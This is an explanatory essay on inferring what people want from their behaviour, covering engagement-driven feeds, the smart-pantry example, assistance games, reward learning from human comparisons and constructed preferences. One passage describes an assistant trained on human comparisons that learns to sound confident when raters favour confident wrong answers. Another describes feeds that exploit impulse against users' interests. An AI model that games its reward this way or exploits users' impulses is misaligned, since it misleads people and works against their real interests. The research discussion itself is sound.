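Most large websites choose what to show people by predicting what they will click on, watch or reply to. This serves users well if they click on what they want to see, but people often do things they would rather not do. A system that learns from their behaviour therefore needs a way to distinguish actions that reflect what they want from actions that don't.

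### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023) use the term "inversion problem" for tasks in which a system predicts behaviour but its users care about a state of mind, such as a preference or a considered judgement. The designer has to infer the state of mind from behaviour, much as sonar works out the distance to an object from the time an echo takes to return. Sonar engineers can do this because they know the speed of sound in water, and a designer inferring preferences similarly has to know how preferences lead to behaviour.

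Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer's only aim is to please her so that she will buy another one. She can't resist Doritos, so she has always kept just a few small bags at home. The pantry records that she always eats these and gradually replaces them with more and larger bags. She ends up eating far more than she wants to.

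Suppose the first two small bags in a week are worth 3 units each to her, and every further bag leaves her 2 units worse off. She eats whatever is there. Two bags give her a benefit of 6 units, while seven leave her 4 units worse off than if she had none. A perfect predictor of her behaviour would forecast that she eats all seven bags if the pantry stocks seven. The pantry would waste no food, and tests on new weeks would find no errors in the forecasts, but the pantry would still be stocking the wrong food.

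Randomised data, which solved the problem of the courteous drivers, would not help here either. If the manufacturer varied the number of bags at random, it would find that she always eats all of them. Better evidence comes from her shopping before she owned the pantry, when she chose small bags on purpose. Her purchases are behaviour too, but the designer has to know that they are a better guide to her wishes than what she eats.

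Systems that read X-rays have a similar problem, because they usually learn from radiologists' recorded diagnoses. *The Inversion Problem* cites research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. If 8 in 100 diagnoses are wrong at the start, up to 10 in 100 might be wrong by the end. A system that predicted every diagnosis perfectly would reproduce all of these errors. If the records included hours worked, it could instead predict what the radiologist would have said at the start of the shift. But the designer would have to know from another source that tiredness makes diagnoses worse, since the records show only that the diagnoses change.

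Combining the judgements of many experts removes their random errors but not the errors they share. For example, baseball umpires as a group call a strike zone that is shorter and wider than the one in the rule book. A machine that learned from their calls would call the same zone, however many games it learned from.

### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had earlier described the self-control problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They assume that a website's operators want to benefit its users, so a conflict between users' interests and profit can't explain the result.

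In their model, two systems control a user's behaviour. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. Each item she reads or watches has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it is still interested. Staying for another item costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The average number of items per visit is

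T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her average net benefit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she consumes while system 2 is interested, and the second covers those she consumes on impulse afterwards. If S would be negative, system 2 keeps her away from the site. The table applies the formulas to four invented kinds of content, with v = 2 and W = 1.

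| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| Even harder to stop | 4/5 | 6/7 | 0 | 0 |

A website that only counts items cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because use rises from 5 items to 9 in both, while her benefit goes up by 80% in one and down by 80% in the other. If the website keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, her use rises to 10 items, where she gets no benefit, and then her use drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

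Content that is hard to stop isn't always bad for users, because it may also be more valuable. Suppose v rises in step with p, from 2 towards 3. The user's benefit then increases from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that.

The website could get more information by asking users how satisfied they were after each visit. If satisfaction falls as visits get very long, impulse is probably keeping people there. The website could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the third row, the user wanted 5 items and consumed 9. But the website should not simply minimize this difference, because it is zero when nobody visits.

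This is an agent model with a built-in bias, and it treats system 2's goals as the person's real ones. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though plausible for crisps. The model shows that use and benefit can move in opposite directions, but measuring how often they do requires field data.

### What feeds show and what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's personalised feed with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from the feed of each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

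Overall, people rated the personalised feed's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The personalised feed's political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the personalised feed. Engagement was therefore a misleading guide to what people said they wanted from political tweets, but not from tweets as a whole.

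Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the personalised feed. But the drop in political hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such attacks greatly reduced this problem. A real platform also has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, and might find polite ones from the other side that people would like to read.

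A more recent study suggests how a feed may come to conflict with people's values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with participants' own (−0.15). The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

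People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well. Their replies did not, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system that treats an angry reply as a sign of interest will show the person more posts that anger them.

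Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation with an experiment. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagements, which would be about 65 of the 961 they analysed. Somebody who values caring may also want to read about cruelty in order to oppose it, so she might still want to see a post that conflicts with her values.

Ranking feeds by something other than engagement does not necessarily make users happier. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. It randomly assigned 9,386 users to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations.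 Use of X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while use of Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts. But people reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not measurably change. None of the five rankings was based on what users said they wanted, so the trial doesn't show how well such a ranking would work.

### Rushed and deliberate choices

If some kinds of behaviour reflect people's wishes better than others, a designer could give those kinds more weight. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether choices made in a hurry are more prejudiced, and whether algorithms trained on those choices are too. They had 981 people choose films from recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested their race and sex. Some participants had 15 minutes, while others had five and a clock that counted down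 in milliseconds.

Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For hurried participants the difference was 3.1 points. In a second experiment with 753 white men, neither hurried nor unhurried participants showed significant favouritism.

The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place for the other algorithm. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the choices had shown no clear favouritism. Ranking can magnify small differences. If a program predicts that people will choose one film 18% of the time and another 17.9% of the time, it will always list the first higher.

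Agan and colleagues also looked at two Facebook algorithms. In a separate survey, people said they put more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts. Among 662 American users, the News Feed algorithm ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.2 places higher than other posts the user wanted to see just as much. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no detectable favouritism among 436 of these users. A smaller study in India, with groups defined by religion, had similar results.

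The laboratory results are better evidence about haste, because the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but for suggested friends they asked only how familiar each person was, and people don't want to befriend everyone they recognise.

Some favouritism seems to be a product of haste, but some is what people want even after deliberation. In the Facebook study, people's considered ratings showed little preference for posts by their own race. But in the Twitter study, ranking by considered answers reduced the number of posts from the other political party.

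### Why a helper needs goals

A system that imitates people can do better than them only by avoiding their random slips. To correct their systematic mistakes, it needs information about what they are trying to achieve. This is the main argument for agent models in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan formalised the idea as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function, updates them by observing the person, and tries to maximise their expected reward.

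In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), a woman named Harriet values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ, and a robot named Robbie doesn't know θ. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If Harriet were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04, rather than one of each, worth $1. But two paperclips would lead Robbie to make 90 more, for a total of $47.84. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each and the total is $51. Harriet does best to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

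Robbie therefore does far more for Harriet than he would by copying her. But she is choosing partly to inform him, and he has to take this into account. If he assumed she was ignoring him, he would conclude from her choice of one of each that θ was almost exactly 0.5. This error would be harmless here but might matter in a larger task.

Russell also argues that a machine that is uncertain about people's goals has a reason to let them switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want. The argument depends on the machine having a reasonable model of how people's decisions reflect their goals. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, showed that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally. They also found that it does worse if it is wrong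 about what people care about or how rational they are, and concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience.

### Whether more data would be enough

In a 2015 essay, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether machines can infer what people want from what they do. He imagines a machine that has unlimited computing power and knows what a person would do in any situation. Even then, he argues, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable description of what the person wants.

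The impossibility theorem discussed earlier concerns the same imaginary case, but Christiano's argument is more practical. A machine that only has to match a person can copy her errors too. To do better than she does, it needs a model of her errors, which determines which of her actions it will improve on. That model is therefore the most important part of the system.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily produce a better model of errors. A detailed simulation of the pantry owner's brain could forecast every snack without marking any of them as a mistake. A model that mistook the owner's lapses for preferences could forecast equally well, as with the procrastinating student.

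Whether a helper needs only an approximately correct model of people depends on how much the model's errors distort the inferred reward. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally long roads, and noisy rationality with β = 1 and costs in minutes describes her choices. An analyst who sees her take the first road with probability P will infer that she dislikes the second as much as ln(P/(1 − P)) extra minutes of driving. If a slight habit raises P from 50% to 51%, the estimate changes by only 0.04 minutes. If the habit raises P from 99% to 99.9%, the estimate rises from 4.6 to 6.9 minutes, and a navigation system might send her on much longer detours to avoid the second road. As P approaches 100%, the estimate grows without limit.

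In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that small biases, if chosen to do the most damage, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also showed that, under certain assumptions about how behaviour depends on reward, the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded in 2024 that even very mild misspecification, such as a slightly wrong discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the reward. These findings are compatible because the proportional limit applies only where its assumptions hold. Better human models are therefore worth working on, but a designer can't assume that a model that predicts behaviour almost perfectly will recover goals almost perfectly.

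### Asking people

A simpler way to find out what people want is to ask them. A website can't ask about every post, but *The Inversion Problem* suggests using a small survey to learn where behaviour and preferences differ, then applying the result to everyone. Suppose users click on 30% of celebrity stories and 20% of science stories, but a survey finds that they are glad to have seen 10% of the celebrity stories and 18% of the science stories. The website could then give less weight to clicks on celebrity stories, including clicks by people who never took the survey.

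People may also find it hard to say what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) had a language model interview users about their ideal feed, suggest refinements and raise cases they hadn't thought of. Users preferred the resulting feed to a baseline in 48% of cases and the baseline in 29%, and were neutral in the rest. A version with part of the method removed did no better than the baseline. The interviews helped most when people had left their particular tastes out of their first description.

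*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a several-month trial on a live platform in the United States and Canada. Users could say what they wanted more or less of by pressing buttons that a language model wrote to suit the situation. The buttons alone increased clicks on the controls but did not significantly improve the feed. When the system also stored people's dislikes and removed matching posts, measures associated with bad experiences fell. These measures were indirect, so the trial is weaker evidence about whether users were more satisfied.

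Developers of AI assistants rely heavily on stated judgements. A common method, which Christiano helped develop, asks people to compare two answers and fits a reward r so that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is noisy rationality with β = 1, applied to the person judging. Asking people therefore still requires a model of them, but of how they judge instead of how they act. If they tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones because they don't check the facts, the fitted reward will favour confidence, and an assistant trained to maximise it may learn to sound confident.

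People may also give answers that make them look good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to avoid this by having 20 young Americans design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants gave weight to accuracy and diversity, and found their feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. But they were judging their own work, and the researchers had excluded people whose behaviour already matched what they said they wanted.

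### Whether there is a fixed goal to find

These methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran experiments that cast doubt on this. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but demanded a higher price to sell the second. No single value for each bet explains both answers. An analyst could assume that people err either in choosing or in pricing, but the answers don't show which.

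Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that participants weighed values such as accuracy and entertainment differently depending on an imaginary reader's social circumstances. *The Inversion Problem* defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, but acknowledges that nobody can measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Different ways of encouraging deliberation could well lead the same person to different choices.

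If so, the way a helper asks can influence the answer. An interviewer that raises unexpected cases may help someone discover what she already wanted, or may give her a new preference. She could like the resulting feed either way. It is then unclear which preference the system should serve, as with recommenders that change people's tastes.

The way a question is asked affects what people say they want more for some goals than for others. Drivers want to avoid collisions however they are asked, so a car can safely assume that goal. When people give different answers to different ways of asking, an AI system has less reason to act on any one answer, and could show the person the conflict and let her decide. An automated pantry, for example, could tell its owner how much she has been eating and ask her to set a weekly limit.

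Some researchers would rely less on preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, much as a good doctor does more than give patients whatever they request. An AI system that runs a pantry might then be required not to encourage overeating, whatever its owner's snacking suggests about what they want. But somebody has to set these standards, and people who want different things are likely to disagree about the standards too.
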